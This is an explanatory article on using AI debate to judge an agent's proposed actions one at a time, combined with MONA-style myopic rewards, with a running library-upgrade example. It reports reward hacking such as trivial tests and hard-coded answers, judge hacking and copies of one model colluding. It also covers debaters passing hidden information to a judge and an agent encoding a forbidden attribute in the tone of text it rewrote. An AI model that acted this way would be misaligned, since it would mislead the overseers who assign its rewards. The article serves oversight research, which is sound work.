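# Debate over the merits of a single proposed agent action

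## Background: judging an agent one action at a time

Debate over a single proposed action is a method for supervising AI agents during training. An agent proposes its next step, AI debaters argue over whether the step is a good one, and a judge weaker than the debaters reads the arguments and gives a verdict, which becomes the agent's reward for the step. The method combines two proposals. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves by judging a debate between two such systems. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) suggested rewarding each action on its own, by how good it looks for the future, so that no action earns credit for later rewards.

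### Agents, actions and rewards

An agent is a program that acts in steps, and today it usually runs on a large language model. At each step it is in a *state*, which is the current situation, such as the files in a code repository and the results of earlier commands. It then chooses an *action*, one unit of behaviour such as a tool call, a code change or a chess move, which changes the state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by assigning numbers called *rewards* to the agent's behaviour and making highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The rules of chess determine the rewards in that game, but for most work that people want done, somebody has to look at the behaviour and score it.

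Suppose a company's billing and reporting services depend on the same software library, and the installed version has a security hole. A coding agent proposes upgrading to the new version and rewrites the few lines in the billing service that the upgrade would break. All the tests pass. The judge must now accept or reject this one code change.

Suppose the change has a flaw. In the old version, a sum too large for its number type wrapped around to a negative value, and the reporting service checks for negative totals and redoes the sum with a larger type. The new version raises an error instead. No test covers a total that large, so the quarterly report will crash some weeks after the upgrade goes live.

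Flaws of this kind occur in practice, so an upgrade that looks plausible can still be a bad action. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) collected 203 real library upgrades that required changes to code that depends on the library, and asked coding agents to carry them out. The best of ten agent set-ups completed 100 of them (49.3%). One task involved a database project whose query engine had changed its overflow behaviour much as in the example. Two agents restored the old behaviour, which was the wrong repair. Luo and colleagues also cite a September 2026 report by Spotify about an automated upgrade that passed the company's existing checks and then failed after deployment. The benchmark results can't be used to estimate how often upgrades go wrong in general, because the benchmark includes only upgrades that needed a repair, and AI companies have since released stronger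 models.

### Why a judge may be unable to tell

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much help a human supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks. There are others a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In harder tasks, the behaviour is too difficult to understand unaided, or an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to spot. In its 2018 announcement of debate, OpenAI gave the examples of an agent working in computer security and an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots.

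The library upgrade is one of these harder cases, even though every line of it is readable. A reviewer who checks the changed lines will find nothing wrong, because the problem is in a service that the change does not touch. To find it, the reviewer has to know how the new version does arithmetic, know about an old workaround in the reporting code, and have some reason to connect the two.

One remedy is to have a second AI system point out flaws. But an alleged flaw may be just as hard to assess as the original action, and the allegation may have flaws of its own. Irving and colleagues use the board game Go to illustrate the solution. A novice cannot judge a move proposed by a superhuman Go program. The novice can instead ask another copy of the program for the best countermove, ask the first copy to answer that, and continue until the game ends, when judging only requires counting the score.

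### The 2018 debate game

In its simplest form the game has two debaters and a human judge, and it runs in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one side's win is the other's loss, and each debater maximizes its own probability of winning.

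The judge might be told to pick the debater who "said the most useful true thing." Neither debater has to defend a position it believes is false.

The paper's example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge never sees every consideration for and against both places. The debaters follow a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments, and if both play well, the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree.

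The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who makes a false statement should expect to lose to an opponent who exposes it, and honesty becomes the best strategy. They treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold only in some settings, and they support it with complexity-theory results about idealized judges and one small experiment. The judge in the experiment was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to commit to a wrong digit beforehand, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. That is a large gain, but neither debater could misreport a pixel, so the game is a poor guide to arguments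 in words.

Most of the paper concerns questions with a single answer, and agents come up only in a short passage in a list of complications. There the desired output is a sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on, and the agent can compute each action only after taking the previous one. Irving and colleagues conclude that training needs one debate per action. At test time the agent produces its actions without debate, just as a question-answering system can stop after the second step of the game.

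During training, every change the coding agent proposes gets its own debate. Once the agent is at work, its upgrades go ahead without debate, so the debates protect the company only through the habits they trained into the agent. Debating every change in training also requires a great many verdicts. One suggestion in the same list of complications is to train a model to predict the human judge's decisions, so that people need to judge only a fraction of the debates.

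The passage is a couple of sentences long and leaves the idea to future work. It does not specify how the verdict on one action should interact with the verdicts on later ones, which matters a good deal.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Reinforcement learning ordinarily gives an action credit for everything that follows from it. Write *r*(*s*, *a*) for the reward for action *a* in state *s*, *T* for the last step, and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In state *s*ᵢ the ordinary objective favours the action

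$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\Big( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]\Big).$$

The expectation covers all the later states and actions that the choice leads to. Myopic optimization deletes that term:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\; r(s_i, a).$$

The one-step objective alone gives an agent little reason to do groundwork, since reading the library's migration guide earns nothing by itself. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) therefore has the agent maximize *r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*), where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without waiting to see the outcome. Reading the migration guide now earns a reward because the overseer expects it to help.

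Judging an agent one action at a time is meant to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step when the high return required at least two of the steps together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a hypothetical agent whose reward depends on how many of its code changes go live. The agent learns to write mediocre tests that are easy to pass, even though subtle problems will surface after deployment.

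The coding agent could do the same in two steps, first loosening the test suite and then submitting a careless upgrade that passes it. Under the ordinary objective, the reward for the upgrade counts toward the first step, so training reinforces loosening the tests. The one-step objective excludes that later reward, so loosening the tests is rewarded only if the overseer approves of it when it happens. This safeguard works even if the overseer would never have noticed the connection between the two steps.

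Farquhar and colleagues state in a theorem that a MONA agent choosing action *a*ᵢ has an incentive to influence the current state and the two current rewards, but not any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The result depends on approval not using observed outcomes. In one experiment, the researchers computed approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result, and multi-step reward hacking returned.

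A test-driven development experiment shows the difference between ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA in a language model. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward rose while its score on held-out tests stayed low. With MONA and exactly the same feedback, measured reward was lower and the held-out score was higher. The task had only two steps, and the researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The experiment therefore demonstrates the mechanism but is weaker evidence of how large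 the effect would be in a realistic agent.

MONA can prevent an agent from learning good actions that humans don't recognize as good. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, top players first took it for a blunder. Any human overseer would have given the move little approval, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that loss for strongly superhuman systems and do not recommend the method for current ones. They also do not claim that MONA guarantees against multi-step hacks, since an agent may stumble into one whose every step looks good, or pursue one for reasons that its rewards never encouraged.

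### The gap that remains

The method does not address *single-step* reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that the agent still has an incentive to make its plan look as good as possible right now. In some runs of the test-driven experiment, the model wrote a function that was one long if-else statement with a branch for each test case. Another example is the upgrade with the hidden overflow problem, a single action that looks fine. A judge who accepts it teaches the agent that such upgrades are good.

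The case for accepting this trade is that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans, because they leave less room for tampering with the evaluation, and that designers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage. Both points are reasonable, but the method assumes them and doesn't establish them. For example, a library upgrade is a natural single step for a coding agent, but it can take down a service. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, so a better overseer allows larger steps.

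Much therefore depends on the overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when a learned model gives the approval. In its grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the original results, ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time, while MONA with a perfect overseer led to no hacking and to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. With the best learned overseer, hacking stayed at zero but intended behaviour fell to 11.9%. That drop can't all be attributed to the overseer, because the run had 1,536 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original.

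Debate is one way to strengthen the judge of a single step, and readers of the blog post raised the idea in the comments. One imagined models arguing for and against every basic action, with a third model as judge, but worried that the agent would learn to hack the judge. Someone replied that an ordinary human or AI overseer would be enough for agents of modest ability. Another commenter suggested having a person compare two possible next steps with the debaters' help, and argued that a person's approval is harder to hack for one step than for the result of a weeks-long task.

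Researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, where the judge hears from only one side, to find out whether the opposing debater contributes anything. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a baseline in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time. They meant it as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model can learn to sound truthful without being so. But forcing the expert to defend wrong answers can make consultancy look worse than it is. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore use *open consultancy*, in which the model argues for the solution it produced and no critic replies. For the library upgrade, the coding agent would truthfully tell the judge that the security hole is closed and the tests pass, while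 in a debate a critic could also bring up the quarterly report.

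## Who argues for and against the action

A judge who cannot find a flaw alone depends on someone else to point it out, so the choice of who argues matters. Designers must decide whether anyone argues for the action, whether that should be the agent that proposed it, and whether the critic may agree.

### Five possible casts

The acting agent can defend its own action. Suppose the critic opens the debate over the library upgrade by saying, "The reporting service looks for negative totals to catch overflow. The new version raises an error instead, so the quarterly report will crash." The coding agent replies, "I updated every affected line in the billing service, and all the tests pass." This is true but doesn't address the reporting service. A careful judge will notice that and reject the upgrade, but a hurried one may not. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study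 of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a similar arrangement. A model called Alice submits a solution and a model called Bob criticizes it, with turns for rebuttal. Each model reasons privately before replying, and the judge and the opponent see only the reply. The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, but exempted Alice's solution.

A separate copy of the model can take over the defence. It reads the same repository and code change, with instructions to argue for acceptance. It might say, "The old version has a known security hole, and waiting leaves every invoice exposed." If the critic then brings up the quarterly report, the copy has to look into it, because it does not have the reasoning that led the agent to the change. Debate researchers often use two instances of one model. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* summarizes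 a research agenda by Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham in which each instance argues for an assigned answer to a two-choice question, usually before a human judge.

A third option is to have no proponent. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* compares sending a proposal straight to the judge, adding a critique, and adding both a critique and a rebuttal. With only a critique, the warning about the quarterly report goes unanswered and the judge rejects the upgrade, which is the right result. But the critic might also falsely say "The new version no longer works with your database." Nobody would correct it, and a judge who can't check would reject a good upgrade. Even without a proponent, the agent can still argue for its action by writing "checked against all services" in the description of its code change.

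Two candidate actions can each have an advocate. One advocate argues for upgrading now because the security hole is open today. The other argues for first searching the company's code for anything that relies on the old overflow behaviour, because nobody has tried the reporting service's check for negative totals with the new version, and the search takes a minute. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Beth Barnes described a related form of debate in which two models each propose an option and then offer criticism.

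When a debate compares two candidate actions, the better one may still be bad, and the advocates may not engage with each other's arguments. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post about code, logic and mathematics problems, reports the second weakness. The researchers dropped debates between two proposers early on because a debater judged only on the quality of its final answer has no incentive to engage with the other one. Some systems compare candidates without advocates. *No Action Without a NOD* (2026) includes a "debate" baseline for a customer-service agent, in which a judge model reads the conversation and three candidate next actions, then votes for the safest and most accurate one that complies with policy. The judge's prompt doesn't include arguments from anyone else, so this baseline is closer to a vote than a debate.

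Finally, the critic may be free to agree. It could report, "I searched for code that depends on the old overflow behaviour and found a check in the reporting service. Reject." In a different code base, it could report, "I searched and found nothing. Accept." A post of the same name that covers only code and logic, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes this design. A proposer generates an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees and can give reasons, and the judge labels the answer correct or incorrect. This makes the critic's stance informative by itself. If the critic always has to object, the judge can learn only from the content of the objection. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit of debate at test time came from the critic's opening stance.

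### The exchange under the MONA post

The 2025 comment thread under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues covers the use of debate on an agent's individual steps in some detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his forecasts of AI progress, asked what MONA would look like for a general-purpose agent that operates a computer. The AI Alignment Forum page *All of Daniel Kokotajlo's Comments + Replies* reproduces his question and the first answer.

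In Kokotajlo's sketch, one debater argues for each basic action, another argues against it, and a judge evaluates it. Together they produce about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per action, without seeing what the action led to. The judge's evaluation directly determines the agent's reward. Kokotajlo feared judge hacking, and one possible remedy was to make the judges copies of the agent with more time to think, so that they improve when the agent does.

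Rohin Shah, a co-author of the post, found the setup reasonable but saw no need for debate with an agent that weak. Shah gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table, where an inattentive overseer might approve a click on the "Menu" link. The agent should then go back, and an overseer who can see the history will approve that and then the click on "Book". The agent wastes a few clicks but is still useful. Shah also recommended much larger actions, each perhaps a hundred clicks long.

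This objection is convincing for mistakes that show up at once and are easy to undo, but after the library upgrade, the history looks fine until the quarterly report runs. A fairly weak agent could propose such an upgrade, and an ordinary overseer could approve it. Flaws are also harder to spot in larger actions, so Shah's second recommendation makes a critic more useful.

A longer reply, apparently by Caleb Biddulph, who co-wrote the MONA paper, considers agents at or slightly above human level. The actions here are steps in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The recipe has these parts:

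1. A human rater receives a problem, an intended solution, the reasoning so far and two possible next steps.
2. Each debater argues for its assigned step, and they go back and forth until the rater settles on one.
3. The rater considers clarity as well as progress. A correct leap that the rater can't follow ranks below a series of smaller steps that each make sense.
4. A judge model learns to imitate the rater.
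5. The debaters learn to convince the judge model that their assigned steps are best.
6. A score derived from the judge model trains MONA's approval model.
7. People keep rating throughout training, while the AI systems improve.

Debaters are needed because the agent's reasoning eventually becomes too long for a person to read. A debater might point out that an impressive step only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier, or that a step that seems pointless may contain a hidden message. They might also defend an incorrect step because it brings the agent closer to the answer.

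The recipe assumes that a person helped by debaters is hard enough to fool. The commenter thought this assumption was pretty safe for agents that are below superhuman level and use less than a million tokens of reasoning. The commenter also expected that keeping a person involved would at least rule out actions that are obviously bad to humans, such as gibberish. This would not stop the library upgrade, which looks fine. The intended solution in the first part also helps the rater considerably. Many training problems come with one, but someone choosing between two ways to change a company's live software would not have one.

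### Should the agent defend its own action?

The main reason to let the agent speak is that a step that looks pointless may make sense once the agent explains what it plans to do next. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to depend on "the agent explaining why the action is valuable", and they mention that an agent could devise a new strategy and explain to people why it would work. Explanations could recover some of the good actions that MONA loses when overseers don't recognize them. For example, if the coding agent proposed to spend an hour reading the reporting service's code, a judge might consider that a waste of time. The agent could answer that the new library handles overflow differently and that the reporting service adds up large sums.

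Knowing the plan helps the judge much less with the bad upgrade. If the agent has overlooked the reporting service, even a sincere account of its reasons will omit the problem. If it knows about the problem, it has an incentive to keep quiet. Self-defence is therefore most useful when the judge might reject a good action because it looks bad. MONA's remaining weakness is that the judge may approve a bad action because it looks good. If the agent reasons in private, the judge also sees only the reasons the agent chooses to present.

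The main argument against self-defence is that when one model writes both the code change and its defence, training on the verdict can reinforce a better defence as easily as a better code change. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes this as a general problem with debate training, which encourages debaters to persuade the judge, whether or not they are honest, and updates them while the judge usually stays fixed. A separate defender would help if the designers kept it fixed or trained it separately, because the agent's training would then reinforce only the proposal. The verdict would still depend partly on how well the defender argued.

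Some evidence suggests that a long defence can mislead when nobody opposes it. In the version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* that includes mathematics, transcripts from the less capable models showed false agreement much more often under full consultancy, where the proposer keeps arguing for its answer, than after a single opening statement or in a debate. A critic seems to remove much of that danger, and Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals in a debate neither improved nor worsened the verdicts. But they measured this at test time, and training would select for rebuttals that persuade the judge.

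Copies of one model might also collude. The recipe's author would use instances of the agent as both debaters and judge, unless there was reason to fear this. If the debate is zero-sum, a critic that lets a flaw pass gives up a win, so the two debaters cannot both gain by cooperating within that debate. This incentive doesn't restrain a judge, who isn't rewarded for winning, and it has less effect on a critic that can agree without penalty. Copies can also make the same mistake without colluding, since whatever made the agent overlook the reporting service may make its copy overlook it too.

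One precaution is to keep judging separate from arguing. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), an independent language model rules on each challenge and rebuttal. It makes no arguments, has no position of its own and cannot see the personas of the models that argue. The paper cites earlier work for the claim that debaters typically agree too early without this separation. The separation addresses agreement among the debaters but does not limit what a single debater can convey to the judge.

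### Accurate arguments can carry a second message

A debater acting alone can use its speaking turns for something other than the question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, prove that a debater can win, stay accurate enough to survive an honest critic's challenges, and still pass extra information to the judge. In their example, a debater can establish that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that points to neglected maintenance, which the judge was never asked to consider.

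In 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced a mathematical version of debate about a long computation with random elements, written out as *T* bits. Debater A claims that the computation outputs 1 with probability at least 2/3. In each round *t*, A estimates the probability *p*ₜ that the next bit is 1, and a jointly drawn random number then sets the bit according to that estimate. Critic B can stop the debate and challenge the estimate. The judge then samples that step many times, and A loses if the estimate differs from the sample average by 1/(4*d*) or more. The value of *d* is 150*K*, rounded up, where *K* describes how sensitive the computation is to small errors. If B never objects, the judge accepts the last bit as the result.

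An honest A reports the average p̄ₜ of its own samples. A biased A knows a hidden fact *Q*, which is either 1 or −1, and shifts every estimate slightly in that direction:

$$\hat p_t = \bar p_t + \Delta Q,$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off. Holland and colleagues show that if Δ is smaller than 1/(16*d*), an honest critic almost never has grounds to object. A's chance of winning stays within 1.4 percentage points of the computation's true probability of outputting 1. Meanwhile the bits that the judge sees reveal information about *Q*. If *h* is the initial uncertainty about *Q* in bits, the amount revealed is at least of the order of

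$$h \cdot \min\{1,\ \Delta^2 T\}.$$

Each round reveals very little, but the total grows with the number of rounds.

With *K* = 1, the bias has to stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds, ignoring constant factors the theorem doesn't specify. Each round is one bit of a computation, while a debate about a library upgrade might consist of four short speeches. We therefore can't use the formula to estimate how much those speeches could convey. A speech leaves far more choice than a slightly biased bit, because the debater selects which facts to mention and in what order. The result is theoretical and involved no trained models, so it establishes that accuracy doesn't close the channel, but not that AI debaters would use it.

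Holland and colleagues also offer a partial fix, which lets the critic challenge A's average error over the last *W* rounds as well as its error in a single round. If A has a steady bias of at least 1/(*d*√*W*), it then has at most a 1 in 150 chance of winning, while an unbiased A defending a true claim still wins at least 3 times in 5. A longer window means more work for the judge. Because the check uses the average signed error, a debater could pass it by pushing some estimates up and others down in a prearranged pattern. Holland and colleagues therefore say that the fix limits the strategy they studied and does not make the transcript confidential.

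An agent that defends its own actions could most obviously use such a channel to influence how the judge treats later steps. While defending the upgrade, the coding agent could truthfully mention how many bugs the test suite has caught, and the judge might then examine the next change less closely. MONA removes the training incentive for this if the speeches, like the action, are rewarded only for the current verdict. An agent that acquired this aim some other way could still pursue it.

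### Assigned and chosen sides

When designers assign the sides, the judge always hears a case for each answer, but one debater may have to defend something it considers false. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) introduced *open debate* to see what happens when a debater argues for its own choice. A model first answered the question directly. One debater, the protagonist, then argued for that answer, and the other argued for the alternative. In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and equally strong or weaker models judged debates on 128 two-option questions from each of nine sets.

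In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, the judge followed the protagonist less often, and was slightly less accurate when the protagonist was right but much more accurate when the protagonist was wrong. This helps overall if the agent is often wrong, but could hurt if it is nearly always right. Kenton and colleagues did not train the debaters, so the result does not directly show how they would argue after learning which arguments win.

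An agent that defends its own proposal is in the same position as the protagonist in open debate, since it chose the action. The critic in open debate has to oppose that action, which works well for the bad upgrade. For a good upgrade, the critic has to object anyway, and the judge has to recognize that the objection is weak. Allowing the critic to agree avoids this problem, but the critic then needs a reason to look for flaws when agreeing is easier.

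In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, one reader argued that oversight research should test the adversarial setting, even if open consultancy is in some ways the more realistic baseline. The researchers answered that they planned to train models in both settings. In their cooperative game, debaters receive positive and negative rewards when they disagree. When they agree, they receive nothing, or a penalty if both are wrong. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* notes that, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier published experiment with language models had trained debaters that could choose their position.

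The penalty gives the critic a reason to check before agreeing, but applying it requires knowing that both debaters were wrong. The researchers chose code and logic problems because a program can verify the answers. For the library upgrade, the answer is not known until the quarterly report, and under MONA the agent's reward cannot wait that long. So during training, the critic's reward would have to come from the same fallible verdict as the agent's.

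## How the judge's verdict becomes a step reward

The agent and the critic both learn from the judge's verdict, which must first be converted into a numerical reward. Designers can do this in several ways, and the choice affects what each model learns.

### From a proposal to a number

For the library upgrade, one round of training would run like this:

1. The coding agent reads the repository and proposes the upgrade.
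2. The critic and, in some designs, a proponent argue about it.
3. The judge reads the code change and the arguments and gives a verdict.
4. A fixed rule converts the verdict into a number, the step reward.
5. The training algorithm uses only this number to make the upgrade more or less likely in that situation. The agent's next action gets its own debate and its own reward.

The simplest rule gives a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. *Debate as Reward* (2026) uses this strict binary reward to train a model to produce research ideas. Four copies of one frozen model discuss each idea. A moderator opens each round, an analyst breaks the idea into its methodological parts, a critic looks for gaps in the analysis and for reward hacking, and an evaluator makes the final decision. The drawback of a binary reward is that it is the same whether the judge is barely convinced or certain.

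A probability keeps that information, and one way to get it is to ask the judge several times. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge model rules eight times on each solution, and the reward is the share of votes in favour, so six votes out of eight give 0.75. Averaging makes the reward less random but doesn't correct a consistent error. If the judge overlooks the quarterly report every time, the bad upgrade still gets all eight votes.

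MONA's approval is meant to estimate an action's future usefulness. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert could expect to collect after the action, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the expert. A probability of acceptance doesn't meet that condition. A routine upgrade and a brilliant one might both score 0.95, which leaves the agent no reason to look for the brilliant one. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give a graded score between −1 and 1, but say it is unclear how to ask people for such scores.

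A model trained to predict the judge's verdict can replace the judge alone or the whole debate, depending on what it reads. The predictor that Irving and colleagues propose reads the debate, so it replaces only the human judge. They expect it to need less data than the debaters do, since they assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Designers can check it by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate. The recipe from the MONA comment thread adds an approval model trained on a score from the judge model. If the approval model reads only the action, it can score that action without a debate, but it then has to detect flaws without a critic to point them out.

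### What the debaters earn

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents debate as a contest between two systems that each propose a course of action and argue for it. The system that convinces the user gets the reward, so a single reward covers both proposing and debating. When a separate agent proposes the action, designers can set its reward separately from the debaters' rewards. If *v* is the judge's probability of accepting the action, the proponent could receive *v* and the critic 1 − *v*, while the acting agent receives some other function of *v*, perhaps combined with a reward from the environment, as in the sepsis study described later.

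The debaters' payoffs are zero-sum (or add up to a constant, which gives the same incentives), so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The acting agent has no such opponent. The company wants good upgrades whether or not a critic loses an argument over them, and the agent's reward can include penalties that aren't part of the debaters' payoffs. Suppose an accepted action earns the agent 1, a rejected action earns −3, and asking a colleague earns 0. An action with acceptance probability *p* then earns 4*p* − 3 on average, so the agent does better to ask unless *p* is above 75%. The debaters' payoffs can remain *v* and 1 − *v*.

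The critic's payoff also needs care if the critic is allowed to agree. A critic that earns 1 − *v* does best when the judge rejects the action, even if the action is good. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tried two instructions. One told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticize only material flaws, and the other to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training with the same 1 − *v* payoff, critics objected and nitpicked in the same way under both instructions. Telling a critic to agree when appropriate therefore does little if agreeing lowers its reward.

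Separating the payoffs is harder when the agent defends its own action. In the same study, the model's rebuttal received the same reward as its solution, so a clever rebuttal that won the verdict also reinforced the solution.

### Absolute and pairwise verdicts

An absolute verdict concerns one action: accept or reject the upgrade. A pairwise verdict picks the better of two. A common way to turn pairwise choices into rewards is to fit a score *R* to each action so that

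$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}}.$$

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions. The scores rank the actions, but no particular score marks the point where an action becomes acceptable.

This is a problem when both candidates are bad. Suppose the judge must choose between the upgrade with the hidden overflow problem and a version of it that also deletes half of the tests. The judge correctly picks the first, and training reinforces an upgrade that will crash the quarterly report. One solution is to make "do nothing" or "ask the team that owns the reporting service" a candidate. Its score then serves as the missing reference point, because any action that scores lower is worse than not acting. But doing nothing can also cause harm, as it does here by leaving the security hole open.

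An agent could also learn to always ask. Irving and colleagues discuss a similar problem with debaters who admit ignorance, and want the judge to reward an admission only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, since debate would otherwise be useless. The judge could similarly require an advocate for asking to justify it by naming what is unknown, such as whether any service relies on negative totals.

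Pairwise verdicts are attractive mainly because they can find the best action, whereas an absolute verdict would accept any action that is good enough. In the vacation example of Irving and colleagues, a judge who can rank any two destinations needs only two rounds of perfect play to find the best one. If the first debater names anything but the best destination, the second names a better one and wins.

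The available evidence from training is less favourable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also reports an experiment in which the judge compared two solutions to a mathematics problem, without a critic. The model learned to hack the judge faster than with verdicts on single solutions, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The same could happen with two upgrades that both pass the tests, if the judge favours the one with the tidier description. Advocates might have corrected some of these preferences, so the experiment is weak evidence about pairwise debate. In preliminary debate experiments, allowing the judge to declare a draw gave results similar to or worse than training without a critic.

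For an agent that changes live software, it seems sensible to use an absolute verdict to decide whether an action is acceptable, and a pairwise verdict only to choose among the acceptable ones.

### An invented example of error rates

In an invented example, a judge working alone accepts 90% of good actions and 40% of bad ones. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, good actions average 0.9 and bad ones 0.4, a gap of 0.5. A critic helps the judge notice more flaws, so the judge accepts only 30% of bad actions but still accepts 90% of good ones. The gap grows to 0.6, and each verdict gives the agent a clearer signal.

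An improvement of this size is realistic. In the three of five model pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that it reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, while rejection of right answers stayed roughly the same. That stability matters because if the critic's objections had also lowered acceptance of good actions from 90% to 80%, the gap would have gone back to 0.5.

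But the 30% is an average over the bad actions that the agent proposes at the start. Suppose that 2% of those actions are of a kind that the judge accepts 95% of the time, even with the critic's help. They might be upgrades whose only flaw is in a distant service. If the judge accepts the other bad actions about 28.7% of the time, the average is still 30%. But the hard-to-spot actions earn an average of 0.95, more than good actions earn.

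A simple model of training shows what follows. Let *p*₀(*a*) be the initial share of each kind of action, *r*(*a*) its average reward and *t* the amount of training, and let the shares change according to

$$p_t(a) \propto p_0(a)\, e^{\,t\, r(a)}.$$

If half of the agent's actions are good at the start, the shares develop as follows:

| Amount of training *t* | Good actions | Ordinary bad actions | Bad actions accepted 95% of the time | Average reward |
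|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 96.6% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 0.90 |
| 80 | 47.8% | under 0.1% | 52.2% | 0.93 |
| 150 | 2.7% | under 0.1% | 97.3% | 0.95 |

At first the agent improves a lot, because good actions earn much more reward than ordinary bad ones. After that, the only difference left is the 0.05 advantage of actions with hard-to-spot flaws, and training slowly shifts the agent toward them. The average reward rises throughout. Real training is messier, and an agent may never try actions of this kind, but researchers have observed judge hacking in practice, as a later section describes.

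Stopping at *t* = 10 would give a very good agent, and so would a penalty that keeps the agent close to its starting behaviour. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the strength of such a penalty is hard to choose when the overseer can't detect the reward hacking, and the same goes for the stopping time. Someone who sees only the last column of the table has no reason to stop.

Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a bad answer is the more important error, since it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. The example supports their conclusion for a different reason. The two errors shrink the average gap equally, but the agent can move toward whichever bad actions the judge accepts. The result of long training therefore depends on how often the judge accepts the most convincing bad action the agent can find. A critic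 that cut this rate from 95% to 80% would reverse the drift, even if it hardly changed the average acceptance rate over all bad actions.

### Why the verdict must not depend on what happens later

The judge's verdict sets the reward without waiting for the quarterly report, although correcting the reward afterwards would catch the overflow problem. Everitt and colleagues give a practical reason for not waiting. If the question is how to have a healthy climate in 100 years, nobody can train a system by following its advice for a century, but a debate lets the user reward it now. In MONA, leaving the outcome out of the reward is also a condition for safety, because a reward that depends on later results reinforces anything that makes those results look good, including switching off the alert that reports the crash.

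Reward hacking came back when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results of a frozen copy of the agent. The agent, a language model, rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. When approval came from another language model's rating of the rewritten text, the agent's decisions did not depend on nationality. When approval came from the frozen copy's loan decision, the agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the text, which influenced the copy's decision. Each update still used only one step's reward, but that reward now depended on the loan decision that followed the rewrite.

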